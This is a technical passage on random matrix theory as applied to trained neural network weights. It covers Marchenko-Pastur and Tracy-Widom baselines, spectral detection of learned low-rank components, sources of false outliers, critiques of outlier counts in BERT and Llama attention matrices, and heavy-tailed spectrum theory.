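A rough argument explains the edges. Multiplying the matrix by a fixed vector of length 1 gives m random numbers with standard deviation σ, so the result has a length of about σ√m. The largest and smallest singular values are the greatest and least lengths that any vector of length 1 can produce. Choosing the vector from n dimensions to maximize the length adds about σ√n, and choosing it to minimize the length subtracts about as much.

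The law also holds for non-Gaussian entries. If the entries have finite variance, the limiting histogram depends only on that variance, a property called universality. For example, 4096 × 4096 matrices with uniform entries and with Student-t entries (ν = 5) of the same variance have nearly the same spectrum, although their largest entries differ by a factor of more than 20.

The largest singular value also varies very little from one random matrix to the next. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, summarize the known results for its square. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, they imply that the largest singular value is close to

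128σ + 0.16σ·T,

where T follows the Tracy-Widom distribution, with a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27. The largest singular value therefore averages 127.8σ and has a standard deviation of 0.20σ, or 0.16% of its size. For the largest entry of the same matrix, the figure is 4%. About 17% of random matrices have a singular value above 128σ, but only 1% have one above 128.3σ.

The Tracy-Widom distribution is also universal, provided the entries' tails are not too heavy, but the proven bounds on its error at finite sizes are loose. *Convergence rate to the Tracy--Widom laws for the largest eigenvalue* (2021) attributes to Wang a bound of order n^(−2/9), which is 0.16 for n = 4,096 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Simulation is therefore a useful check on the percentages.

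### When a component becomes visible

Suppose training adds a component θuvᵀ to the random matrix, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the component's strength. The component has rank one because it responds to a single input direction. Baik and colleagues found that such a component does not affect the largest singular value until its strength passes a critical level. They proved this for complex Gaussian data in which a few directions have larger variance, and conjectured the same critical level for real data.

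Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, treat the case of a component added to a rectangular noise matrix. A singular value separates from the bulk only if

θ > σ(mn)^(1/4),

and it then lies near

s = √((θ² + mσ²)(θ² + nσ²)) / θ.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the critical strength is 64σ, which is half the upper edge. The formula for s then simplifies to θ + 4096σ²/θ. For one GPT-2 small head (768 × 64), the critical strength is 14.9σ and the upper edge is 35.7σ. For the key weights of one Llama 3 8B layer (4096 × 1024), the critical strength is 45σ and the upper edge is 96σ.

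A component of 70σ can stand out from noise that reaches 128σ because the noise can add to it. Multiplying the whole matrix by v gives a vector of length √(70² + 64²)σ, or about 95σ. Other input directions can give a longer vector by combining v with directions that the noise happens to map towards u. Once θ exceeds 64σ, the best combination gives a greater length than noise alone.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also calculate how well the outlier's singular vectors match u and v. For a square matrix, the squared cosine of the angle between u and the left singular vector, and between v and the right one, is 1 − (σ√n/θ)².

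| Strength θ in a 4096 × 4096 matrix | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| up to 64σ | 128σ | 0 |
| 70σ | 128.5σ | 0.16 |
| 80σ | 131.2σ | 0.36 |
| 128σ | 160σ | 0.75 |

An outlier just past the edge is good evidence that a component exists, but it gives a poor estimate of the component's direction. In practice, the component's strength must reach about 69σ before the outlier passes the 1% level of 128.3σ.

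### One large entry or many small changes

If u and v spread the component evenly, each of their entries is 1/64 or −1/64, and the component changes each entry of the matrix by θ/4096. This change is σ/64 at the critical strength and σ/32 at twice that strength. At twice the critical strength, the largest singular value rises to 160σ, far above what chance would produce. The expected number of entries beyond 4σ rises only from 1,063 to about 1,072, a smaller change than the 33 by which chance alone typically moves that count.

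The component shifts some entries up and others down, so the shifts cancel in the average of all the entries. If every entry shifted upward by σ/64, the average would reveal it, because chance moves that average by only about σ/4096. The component also adds to the sum of squares, but at the critical strength it adds 4,096σ², less than the chance variation of about 5,800σ², so the variance would be little help even if we knew the noise level exactly.

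Conversely, a single entry of 10σ is easy to detect among the entries but doesn't produce an outlier singular value. The chance that a 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix contains an entry that large is about one in four quadrillion, so any test on the largest entry would flag it. In the spectrum, it is a component of strength 10σ whose u and v each have one nonzero entry, and it would have to exceed 64σ to produce an outlier.

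As an intermediate case, suppose training raises every entry in a k × k block by μ. This adds a component of strength kμ. The table gives the approximate μ at which each of three tests, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, detects the block about half the time in a 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix with known σ.

| Block size k | Largest entry | Sum of all entries | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
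| 1 | 6.2σ | 9,500σ | 69σ |
| 8 | 3.9σ | 149σ | 8.6σ |
| 64 | 2.6σ | 2.3σ | 1.1σ |
| 512 | 1.6σ | 0.04σ | 0.13σ |

The largest entry is the best test for small blocks. The sum of the entries is the best test for large ones, but only because all the changes have the same sign. Reversing the signs of half the block's rows makes the block's expected contribution to the sum zero but doesn't change the distribution of the singular values. Learned weights have both signs, so the singular values are usually the safer test for large patterns.

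*Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (Ma and Wu, 2013) studies how close such tests come to the best possible. It compares the sum and the largest entry with a scan that adds up the entries in every possible k × k submatrix. For k = 64, the scan can in theory detect a submatrix with μ ≈ 0.5σ, about half of what the largest singular value needs. But a 4096 × 4096 matrix has about 10²⁸⁴ such submatrices, too many to check. *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix* (Butucea and Ingster, 2011) approximates the scan by alternately choosing the best rows and the best columns from 10,000 random starting points. This doesn't guarantee finding the best submatrix.

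Ma and Wu give a reason to doubt that any fast test can match the full scan. Such a test would also solve the planted clique problem, detecting a small group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. This difficulty does not apply to blocks larger than about p^(2/3) in a p × p matrix (256 for p = 4,096), where adding up all the entries is close to optimal.

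Locating the block requires more than detecting it. Cai, Liang and Rakhlin (2015) report in *Computational and Statistical Boundaries for Submatrix Localization in a Large Noisy Matrix* that picking out the largest entries is a nearly optimal fast method for blocks smaller than about √p, which is 64 here. For larger blocks, methods based on singular vectors can locate weaker signals. For detection alone, they note that tests such as higher criticism lose nothing by treating the matrix as a list of numbers, as long as the signal is strong enough for a fast test to detect.

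Some patterns are hard to detect with either approach. *Statistical and Computational Limits for Sparse Matrix Detection* (Cai and Wu, 2018) considers signals in a p × p matrix with at most k nonzero entries in each row and column, scattered rather than gathered in a block. If k exceeds the cube root of p, which is 16 for p = 4,096, reaching the best possible detection is at least as hard as the planted clique problem. A weight matrix could therefore contain a pattern that is detectable in principle but that no practical test would find.

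### Running the test on a trained matrix

A spectral test of a trained matrix has four steps.

1. Estimate σ, the standard deviation of the part that looks like noise.
2. Calculate the upper edge σ(√m + √n) and add a margin for Tracy-Widom fluctuations.
3. Count the singular values above this threshold. In a matrix that isn't square, values below the lower edge can be informative too.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, including the estimate of σ, on random matrices of the same size, and see how many values it flags.

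The first step, estimating σ, is the hardest because the learned components also add to the variance. Staats and colleagues use the variance of the whole matrix. Thamm and colleagues instead fit the Marchenko-Pastur curve to the bulk, setting its lower edge to the smallest singular value and adjusting σ and the upper edge separately. This allows for the possibility that only part of the spectrum is random. A simpler option is to use the median singular value, which is 51.7σ in a 4096 × 4096 random matrix and hardly changes if a few values are very large.

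The margin matters when a model has many layers. With a threshold of 128σ and no margin, about 17% of random 4096 × 4096 matrices would have an outlier, so a model with 32 random layers would have outliers in about five of them. Adding a margin of 0.3σ reduces the rate to 1% of matrices.

Butucea and Ingster set the threshold for their scan by running it on 100 matrices of pure Gaussian noise and choosing a level that noise exceeded about 1% of the time. The same approach works for singular values, but more than 100 matrices would be better, because with only 100 the 1% level depends on the one or two largest results.

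### What produces false outliers

An error in estimating σ shifts the calculated edge by the same percentage. If the estimate is 1% too small, the calculated edge of a 4096 × 4096 matrix falls from 128σ to 126.7σ, and about five singular values of pure noise lie above it. If the estimate is 5% too small, about 55 do. Si and colleagues discarded entries beyond 3σ for their kurtosis estimates. Doing the same before measuring the standard deviation would make it 1.3% too small for Gaussian entries and produce about eight false outliers. Applying the same trimming to a Gaussian control would reveal the problem.

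Overestimating σ hides real components. For example, 41 components of strength 300σ raise the standard deviation of the whole matrix by 10%, which moves the calculated edge to 141σ. Any component with a strength between 64σ and about 100σ then goes undetected.

Rows of unequal size cause a larger error, even if all the entries are independent. Consider again the matrix in which half the rows have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other half 0.03. The usual formula puts the edge at 128σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole matrix. But the rows with larger entries form a 2048 × 4096 random matrix whose own edge is already about 147σ. The correct edge comes from a "deformed" Marchenko-Pastur law, which Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, describe. For an n × n matrix whose rows have variances vᵢ,

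s₊² = n · min over y of [1/y + average of vᵢ/(1 − vᵢy)],

where y ranges from 0 to 1 divided by the largest variance. If all the variances equal σ², this gives the usual 2σ√n. In the example it gives 148σ, and about 180 singular values lie between 128σ and 148σ. A test with the standard formula would count them all as outliers.

Comparing the matrix with a copy whose rows are each shuffled separately corrects this error, because the copy keeps the row scales. This is the right comparison if uneven rows are not the structure of interest. A full shuffle would mix the rows and bring the copy's edge back to 128σ. Dividing each row by its root mean square, as Ding did before fitting the distribution of entry sizes, also removes the effect. *Universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance matrices with general population* (2013) proves that, once the edge is correct, the fluctuations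 around it are again universal for entries with thin enough tails.

Heavy-tailed entries can also produce outliers without any pattern in their arrangement. Ding and Yang prove that the largest singular value follows the Tracy-Widom distribution if and only if

s⁴ · P(|x| ≥ s) tends to 0 as s grows,

where x is an entry divided by its standard deviation. The detection threshold explains this condition. In an n × n matrix, a single entry produces an outlier if it exceeds σ√n. The expected number of such entries is n² · P(|x| ≥ √n), which is the expression in the condition with s = √n.

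Student-t entries with ν = 5 satisfy the condition because P(|x| ≥ s) falls like s^(−5). At 4096 × 4096, the chance that any entry exceeds 64σ is about 8%, so false outliers are uncommon but possible. With ν = 3 the condition fails. About 27 entries exceed 64σ, and each can push a singular value past the edge. The largest entry is typically around 217σ. *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) proves that when the tail exponent is below 4, the top of the spectrum of a very large matrix follows its largest entries.

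A Gaussian control has no heavy tails, so it would not show the false outliers they cause. A shuffled copy has about as many of these outliers as the original. Uneven rows and heavy tails therefore need different controls, and a trained matrix may have both.

### Singular vectors and the gaps between singular values

A large singular value can come from one huge entry or from a pattern spread over the whole matrix, and its singular vectors show which. In a Gaussian random matrix, the n entries of a singular vector of length 1 look like Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1/√n. This prediction is known as the Porter-Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues compare each vector with it using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

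They also calculate the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's n entries. It is 1 if only one entry is nonzero, 1/n if all entries have equal size, and about 3/n for a random vector. If one extreme entry causes a false outlier, the outlier's singular vectors have a ratio close to 1. In most of the trained image classifiers that Thamm and colleagues examined, the vectors that clearly differed from the random prediction belonged to the largest singular values.

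This test can miss a real component if its singular vectors u and v look Gaussian. The test also depends on the choice of coordinates, so a random rotation of the matrix can make every singular vector look random while leaving the outlying singular values unchanged.

The gaps between neighbouring singular values provide a test that doesn't depend on σ. Thamm and colleagues first rescale the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. For a random matrix, the gaps g should then follow the Wigner surmise,

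p(g) = (πg/2) · e^(−πg²/4).

Small gaps are rare under this law because the singular values of a random matrix repel each other. Only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for points scattered independently along a line. A related test counts the singular values in a window wide enough to hold ten on average. The variance of this count is about 0.9 for a random matrix, compared with 10 for independent points.

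In eight trained image classifiers, Thamm and colleagues found no layer whose gaps between neighboring singular values differed significantly from the Wigner surmise. This is limited evidence of randomness, because a few outliers among thousands of singular values barely affect the distribution of gaps, and the same law holds for many kinds of matrices, whatever the shape of their spectrum. Thamm and colleagues point out that a network trained to imitate another network with random weights could learn its task perfectly and still pass every such test.

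Another of their experiments shows that the effects of training can stay below the detection threshold. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and scaled its output so that it could learn the task through tiny weight changes. The network classified 50.4% of test images correctly. The spectrum of its second layer remained almost exactly Marchenko-Pastur, and the layer's singular vectors and the gaps between its singular values also looked random. But restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something.

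The initial weights acted as noise that hid the much smaller learned change. Thamm and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones, tested the difference, and found a random bulk plus a low-rank component.

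## Which matrices and layers have spectra unlike a random matrix's?

In the language models studied so far, the singular values of query and key matrices deviate more from the Marchenko-Pastur law than those of value matrices. The size of the difference is less certain, because some published counts of outliers use a threshold that most of the outliers in a random matrix would also pass.

### Query matrices and attention-output matrices

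In *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined Llama 3.1 8B and BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. The paper is the first version of *Small Singular Values Matter*. They compared the histogram of each weight matrix's singular values with the Marchenko-Pastur curve for a random matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1/√m, where m is the number of rows. On this scale, the singular values of a square random matrix lie between 0 and 2, whatever its size.

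In both models, query matrices have many more outliers than attention-output matrices, which combine the results of a layer's heads before the layer adds them to the token vectors. Values around 2.5 are common in query matrices but rare in attention-output matrices. Averaged over all layers of BERT, the query and key matrices have outliers above 3, while the largest values of the value and attention-output matrices are below 2.5.

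On this scale, the test can detect a component added to noise if its strength θ exceeds a critical strength of 1, and the component then produces a singular value of θ + 1/θ. A singular value of 3 corresponds to a strength of 2.6, and 2.5 to a strength of 2. Staats and colleagues go too far in concluding that BERT's value and attention-output matrices did not learn features, because an outlier slightly below 2.5 would still come from a component with nearly twice the critical strength.

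Comparison with a fixed reference curve is also sensitive to scale. Enlarging every entry of a random matrix by 25% would raise its largest singular values from 2 to 2.5, outside the curve. Halving every entry of a trained matrix could move a learned outlier from 3 to 1.5, inside the curve. Such shrinkage matters for Llama's attention-output matrices, whose spectra Staats and colleagues describe as dominated by regularization. The revised paper corrects for it by matching the variance.

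Singular vectors provide a check that does not depend on scale. For each vector, Staats and colleagues calculate the probability (p-value) that a random vector would fit the Gaussian prediction at least as badly, then average the p-values of 15 neighbouring vectors. For random matrices, these averages should be near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.075 (the paper gives 0.05). In BERT's query and attention-output matrices, the averages fall well below 0.5 for the largest singular values. In the attention-output matrix of Llama's block 20, they fall below 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum. Attention-output matrices therefore have some singular vectors that are clearly not random, even though their singular values look the most random of any matrix type.

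Trained matrices can differ from random ones at the small end of the spectrum. The lower edge for a square matrix is zero, so singular values can't fall below it and only the singular vectors can reveal learning there. In BERT's key matrices, the vectors with the smallest singular values differ from those of a random matrix. The effect is stronger in the first matrix of each feed-forward layer, which is four times as long as it is wide. Its lower edge is above zero, and in the first block some singular values fall below it. The published version by Staats and colleagues reports departures at both ends of the spectrum as its main finding.

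### Do the outliers match directions in the data?

To test whether the unusual directions are related to language, Staats and colleagues ran BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded the vectors x that enter each weight matrix and averaged the products xxᵀ over all tokens and examples. The leading eigenvectors of this average, which they call the activation covariance matrix, are the directions along which the inputs are largest.

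For each input-side singular vector of a weight matrix, they then took the largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. A value of 1 means an exact match. Random directions would reach about 0.12 because the calculation picks the best of 768 eigenvectors. This estimate comes from the extreme-value formula for 768 Gaussian numbers.

In the first feed-forward matrix of BERT's first block, the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values have an overlap above 0.5 with the inputs, and those in between have a much lower overlap. Averaged over layers, the outlying directions of the query and key matrices also overlap strongly with the inputs, while those of the value and attention-output matrices overlap little.

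The match makes it very unlikely that the query and key outliers are accidents of initialization, but it is weaker evidence that they represent features of language. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of an error signal and an input vector, so updates tend to be largest in directions where the inputs are large, even when the error signal is mostly noise. Staats and colleagues also do not subtract the average input before calculating xxᵀ. If all token vectors share a large common part, that part becomes a leading eigenvector even though it does not distinguish one token from another.

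### Outlier counts in 11 models

Dewage and colleagues cover more models and conclude that query matrices have the most outliers. In Llama 3 8B, they count 1,535 outliers per layer in the query weights, 341 in the key weights and 219 in the value weights. If all the query outliers were learned components, more than a third of the query matrix's 4,096 singular values would stand out from the noise.

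Their threshold depends on an estimate of the noise variance. They take the median of the squared singular values and divide it by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions. Inserting this estimate in the usual formula for the Marchenko-Pastur edge puts the threshold for a squared singular value at

median × (1 + √γ)² / (1 + γ).

For a square matrix this is twice the median, so the threshold for the singular values themselves is √2, or 1.41, times their median. In a 4096 × 4096 random matrix the median is 51.7σ, which gives a threshold of 73σ, whereas the true edge is 128σ. The estimator gives only about a third of the true noise variance for a square matrix, although Dewage and colleagues describe it as approximate and slightly different from the exact median.

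By the Marchenko-Pastur law, a 4096 × 4096 matrix of pure noise would have 1,288 singular values beyond this threshold. They make up 31% of its singular values and account for 72% of the sum of squares. For a 4096 × 1024 matrix, the size of the key and value weights in Llama 3 8B, the threshold is 82σ instead of the correct 96σ. About 138 singular values of pure noise lie beyond it and account for 25% of the sum of squares.

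| Weights | Size | Reported outliers per layer | Expected from pure noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, query | 4096 × 4096 | 1,519 | 1,288 | 231 |
| Llama 2 7B, value | 4096 × 4096 | 1,392 | 1,288 | 104 |
| Llama 3 8B, query | 4096 × 4096 | 1,535 | 1,288 | 247 |
| Llama 3 8B, key | 4096 × 1024 | 341 | 138 | 203 |
| Llama 3 8B, value | 4096 × 1024 | 219 | 138 | 81 |

Noise would therefore produce most of the outliers reported in the square matrices. The differences are still real, because a random matrix's singular values are so evenly spaced that chance would move the counts only one or two away from their expected values.

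The correction alters two of the paper's conclusions. Query weights in Llama 3 8B have 4.5 times as many reported outliers as key weights, but the excess over noise is nearly the same for both, and the key matrix has only a quarter as many singular values. Query matrices therefore have more outliers mostly because they are larger. Dewage and colleagues also report that outliers in the value matrices fall from 1,392 per layer in Llama 2 to 219 in Llama 3, and they connect the drop to grouped-query attention. Random matrices of the same two sizes would show almost the same drop, from 1,288 to 138.

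Matrices of the same shape are safer to compare. In Llama 2, the query weights exceed the noise level by 231 and the value weights by 104. In Llama 3, the key weights exceed it by 203 and the value weights by 81. In both comparisons, the matrices that determine attention scores are more than twice as far from the random baseline as the value matrices. This broadly agrees with what Staats and colleagues found in BERT.

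Even the corrected differences do not equal the number of learned components. Adding 300 components far above the noise to a 4096 × 4096 random matrix raises the number of singular values above the threshold only from 1,288 to about 1,305. The added components also raise the median, and with it the threshold, so fewer of the remaining singular values exceed it. An excess of 231 would require more than a thousand such components, so a broad change in the shape of the spectrum is a more plausible explanation. Rows or columns of unequal size would cause such a change, and Llama's query weights have both.

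Added components change the count more when the matrix is narrower, which is another reason not to compare Llama 3's query weights directly with its key weights. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) warns more generally that a matrix's proportions change the shape of its spectrum, so ignoring them can distort judgments of how well a layer has been trained. For instance, the noise in a 4096 × 1024 matrix has a lower edge of 32σ, not zero as in a square matrix.

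The query-key product W_QK needs its own baseline. Hayase and colleagues point out that the singular values of a product of two independent random square matrices follow a law from the Fuss-Catalan family instead of the Marchenko-Pastur law. For large matrices, the product's largest singular value is about 30% above the Marchenko-Pastur edge for entries of the same variance. A single head's W_Q and W_K are tall and narrow, so the baseline for their product differs from both and is easiest to get right by simulation.

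### Early and late layers

Dewage and colleagues also report the "energy ratio", the share of the sum of squared singular values that comes from values beyond the paper's threshold. This ratio falls from the early layers to the late ones. The faulty threshold alone cannot explain the fall, because all query matrices in a model have the same shape and noise would therefore give them the same ratio (72% in Llama). The fall means that a few directions dominate the early matrices more than the late ones.

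The histograms of GPT-2 small fit this trend. OLMo-1 is an exception, because its query or key weights have unusually uneven magnitudes through most of the network.

Staats and colleagues, by contrast, call their findings consistent across all layers. They mean that the same types of matrix depart from randomness throughout the network, though not necessarily to the same degree, so the two claims are compatible. Their comparison of matrix types also relies largely on spectra averaged over all layers, which would hide a gradual change with depth.

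The studies disagree more directly about attention-output matrices. Dewage and colleagues find that these and the query matrices have the most outliers in models with grouped-query attention, while Staats and colleagues find the attention-output matrices close to random. The threshold explains at least part of the disagreement. In Llama 3 8B, the query and attention-output matrices are both square, so they would rank above the key and value matrices by raw outlier count even in an untrained model.

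### How spectra change during training

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (*Diffract*, 2026) studied the spectra of individual heads in OLMo 2, a family of open language models. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions from scratch on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and also included released models with up to 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. Each training length was a separate run with its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the results compare finished models rather than stages of a single run.

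At initialization, the heads' spectra follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. After 20 billion tokens, they have begun to grow a tail of large singular values. From 100 billion tokens onward, they also have isolated outliers and several narrow peaks. The spectra of feed-forward matrices keep a simpler shape, a bulk with a tail, however long they are trained.

The largest singular values and the overall size of the matrices peak at around 100 billion training tokens and then decrease. At about the same point, some layers develop a much lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions contribute substantially to the matrix. Measuring only at the end of training would miss this turning point.

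Rows with unequal norms may explain some of the narrow peaks. A head's stored query matrix has far fewer rows than columns, for example 128 rows and 2,048 columns. Random rows with that many entries are nearly at right angles to each other, so the singular values stay close to the rows' norms. Sixteen random rows of equal norm would give a cluster of singular values within about 9% of that norm. If those rows had norms 50% larger than the others, the cluster could form a separate peak. Ding found that rows with similar RoPE rotation speeds tend to have similar scales. Borodin and colleagues do not test this explanation, but comparing the matrix with a copy in which the entries are shuffled within each row would test it.

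Spectra can also stay nearly the same while a model learns. Borodin and colleagues trained their models further on specialized text, such as mathematics or computer code. The singular values hardly changed, so a test that uses only them would have found almost no difference between the models before and after this training. When they replaced the singular values of the further-trained matrices with those from before, the models performed just as well. The new abilities came mainly from changes in the singular vectors, especially those near the peaks.

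The changes differ greatly between heads, even within one layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, some heads changed substantially regardless of the new subject, and others changed mostly for one subject, so an average over a whole layer could describe few of its heads well. The changes were much more uniform in the version trained on 20 billion tokens. These results all come from one model family and one optimizer, so other families may develop differently.

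### Noise from training

A spectrum that follows the Marchenko-Pastur law may seem to show that the initial random weights have survived. But training adds randomness of its own. At each step it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains noise. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, write the change in a single weight w as

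w′ = w − αg + (α/√B)·s·η,

where α is the learning rate, g the average gradient, B the number of examples in the batch, s the standard deviation of the gradient between examples and η a random standard Gaussian number.

They then work out how such updates move the squared singular values xᵢ. The average gradient makes each xᵢ drift, noise moves it randomly, and every other value xⱼ repels it in proportion to 1/(xᵢ − xⱼ). Physicists call this process Dyson Brownian motion. The repulsion comes from the noise, so it weakens relative to the drift when α/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, is smaller.

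Aarts and colleagues check the theory on a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple two-layer model for which they know exactly what the squared singular values should become. The model reaches these targets only as α/B goes to zero. Otherwise, the noise separates values that should coincide, with an average gap proportional to √(α/B).

Noise during training also produces random-looking gaps like those Thamm and colleagues found in image classifiers, so those gaps do not show that the weights stayed near their initial values.

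Aarts and colleagues run their second test on a very small GPT with about 210,000 parameters, four layers and four heads per layer. Each head's W_K has 64 rows and 16 columns and starts with uniform random entries. At several points in training, they fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the squared singular values, with the curve's variance and the share of the spectrum it covers as free parameters. The table gives the results for the first layer. The curve's variance is 64 times that of a single entry, so it should start at 1/3.

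| Training step | Variance of the fitted bulk | Share of the spectrum in the bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 80% |

Across the four layers, 15% to 25% of the spectrum ends up in the tail outside the bulk. Each head has only 16 singular values, so this is about two to four per head. The gaps between singular values match the prediction for a random matrix throughout.

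The bulk of the spectrum keeps its Marchenko-Pastur shape while its variance more than doubles. Leftover initial weights cannot explain this, and Aarts and colleagues suggest that Brownian motion has further randomized the lower part of the spectrum. If training added noise independent of the initial weights, that noise makes up about 55% of the bulk's final variance. The correlation between initial and final weights in the bulk would then be about 0.67, and about 27% of these weights would have changed sign. This is compatible with Sakai and Ichikawa's finding that well under half of all signs change during training.

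The evidence for this interpretation is limited. A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many spectra, and learned changes spread thinly over many directions could look like noise. The small GPT was also trained with an optimizer that adapts its step size for each weight, so the predicted dependence on α/B does not apply to it directly.

In larger models, training noise could replace the initial weights almost entirely while the spectrum still matched a random matrix's. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction c at each step. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, c is 0.00003, and the initial values shrink to 5% of their size after 100,000 steps. If each step also adds independent noise with standard deviation τ, the variance of the weights settles near τ²/(2c), and the matrix would follow the Marchenko-Pastur law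 throughout training.

Real gradient noise is less uniform than in this example. It tends to be larger for weights that receive large inputs, so it can make some columns longer than others and distort the bulk. But the bulk can also be distorted without such noise. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* predicts a deformed bulk with isolated outliers at the minimum of the training loss, without assuming noisy updates. It studies a simplified attention layer in which queries and keys share one matrix.

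## What do heavy-tailed spectra say about learning?

Counting outliers makes sense only if a spectrum has a random bulk with a sharp edge. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that in large, well-trained networks the squared singular values thin out gradually, roughly as a power law, with no such edge. On this theory, the exponent of the power law, alpha (α), measures how well a layer has been trained, and calculating it requires no data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers or from averages over whole language models, so it bears only indirectly on query and key weights.

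### From random-like to heavy-tailed

Martin and Mahoney treat a trained matrix as noise plus a learned part, and sort spectra into "5+1" phases by how much the learned part dominates. They produced the five main phases in one layer by changing only the batch size. The layer has a 4096 × 384 weight matrix and belongs to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

| Phase | Squared singular values | Batch size |
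|---|---|---|
| Random-like | follow the Marchenko-Pastur law | 250 or more |
| Bleeding-out | a few lie just past the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | a few lie far past the edge | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | the edge blurs into a long tail | between 2 and 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | a power law fits better than Marchenko-Pastur | 2 |
| Rank-collapse (the "+1") | many are zero | not a matter of batch size: needs an extreme penalty on large weights |

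Test accuracy generally rose as the batches shrank, which fits the idea that heavier tails accompany better learning. But with the learning rate fixed, smaller batches meant noisier gradients and more updates per pass through the data, with 250 times as many at a batch size of 2 as at 500. Either difference could have changed the spectrum and the accuracy separately.

Published networks show the same contrast between phases. In LeNet5, a 1990s digit recognizer that Martin and Mahoney retrained, one layer has a clear Marchenko-Pastur bulk, and the layer's largest squared singular value is about seven times the bulk's upper edge. In a 4096 × 4096 layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they found no Marchenko-Pastur curve that fit, even when they adjusted both the variance and the assumed shape of the matrix, but a power law with α = 2.25 did fit. Of 106 layers from image and language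 models, more than 80% had an α between 2 and 4.

If learned patterns exist at every strength, no threshold cleanly separates them from noise. Dewage and colleagues accept that a heavy-tailed model might divide attention spectra better than the boundary they use. Thamm and colleagues found that the gaps between singular values look random, which is compatible with the heavy-tailed theory because such gaps can occur with any shape of spectrum.

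### How to fit alpha

Let x be a squared singular value above some cutoff x_min. A power law means that the density of such values is proportional to x^(−α), so the number of values above x falls like x^(−(α−1)). Doubling x halves that number if α = 2 and divides it by eight if α = 4. With n values above the cutoff, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ log(xᵢ/x_min).

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool by Martin and colleagues, sets the cutoff to minimize the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted curve. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change alpha, because the cutoff scales with them.

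The fitted range is often so short that many curves look like a power law over it. Among n values above the cutoff, the largest is roughly n^(1/(α−1)) times the cutoff. For 100 values, this is a factor of 100 at α = 2, but only 10 at α = 3 and 4.6 at α = 4.

The formula gives an alpha even for pure noise. The table applies it to the Marchenko-Pastur law for three matrix sizes, with the cutoff set to include either the largest half or the largest tenth of the values.

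| Matrix of pure noise | Alpha, largest half | Alpha, largest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 4096 × 4096 (Llama 3 8B, query) | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 4096 × 1024 (Llama 3 8B, key) | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| 768 × 64 (GPT-2 small, one head) | 5.2 | 16.5 |

An alpha of 2.1 would normally count as a sign of excellent training. The usual safeguard is to check how well a power law fits before interpreting the exponent, and this works for large matrices. When a power law is fitted to the largest half of a square noise matrix's spectrum, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is about 0.17, far too large for 2,048 values drawn from a true power law. But a single attention head has too few singular values for this check to be reliable.

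The estimate is also imprecise for small matrices. If the values behaved like independent draws, the standard error of the estimate would be about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of values in the tail. For a head with α = 3 and n = 20, this is 0.45, not including any uncertainty about the cutoff. Comparing the alphas of two such heads would rarely be informative.

### Heavy-tailed entries and correlated entries

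The theory borrows its categories from random matrices with independent, heavy-tailed entries. Suppose the chance that an entry exceeds t in size falls like t^(−μ). If the tail is heavy enough, each of the largest singular values is close to the size of one huge entry. The chance that a squared singular value exceeds x then falls like x^(−μ/2), and taking the derivative gives

α = 1 + μ/2.

Martin and Mahoney use this relation for μ below 2. For μ between 2 and 4, they expect fitted alphas of roughly 2 to 4 because realistic matrix sizes distort the relation. Entries with μ above 2 have finite variance, so as the matrix grows, most of the spectrum approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law and only a shrinking share of the singular values follows the power law, although Martin and Mahoney describe the whole spectrum as a power law here too.

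They use a heavy-tailed random matrix to model a matrix whose entries are strongly correlated, and do not claim that individual trained weights are heavy-tailed. A matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum even when its entries are not heavy-tailed. For example, suppose a 4096 × 4096 matrix has random singular vectors and squared singular values that follow a power law with α = 3. Each entry is a sum of thousands of small contributions, so the histogram of entries is almost exactly Gaussian. Yet the largest squared singular value is about 64 times the smallest, and about 64 values lie beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge for a matrix of the same variance.

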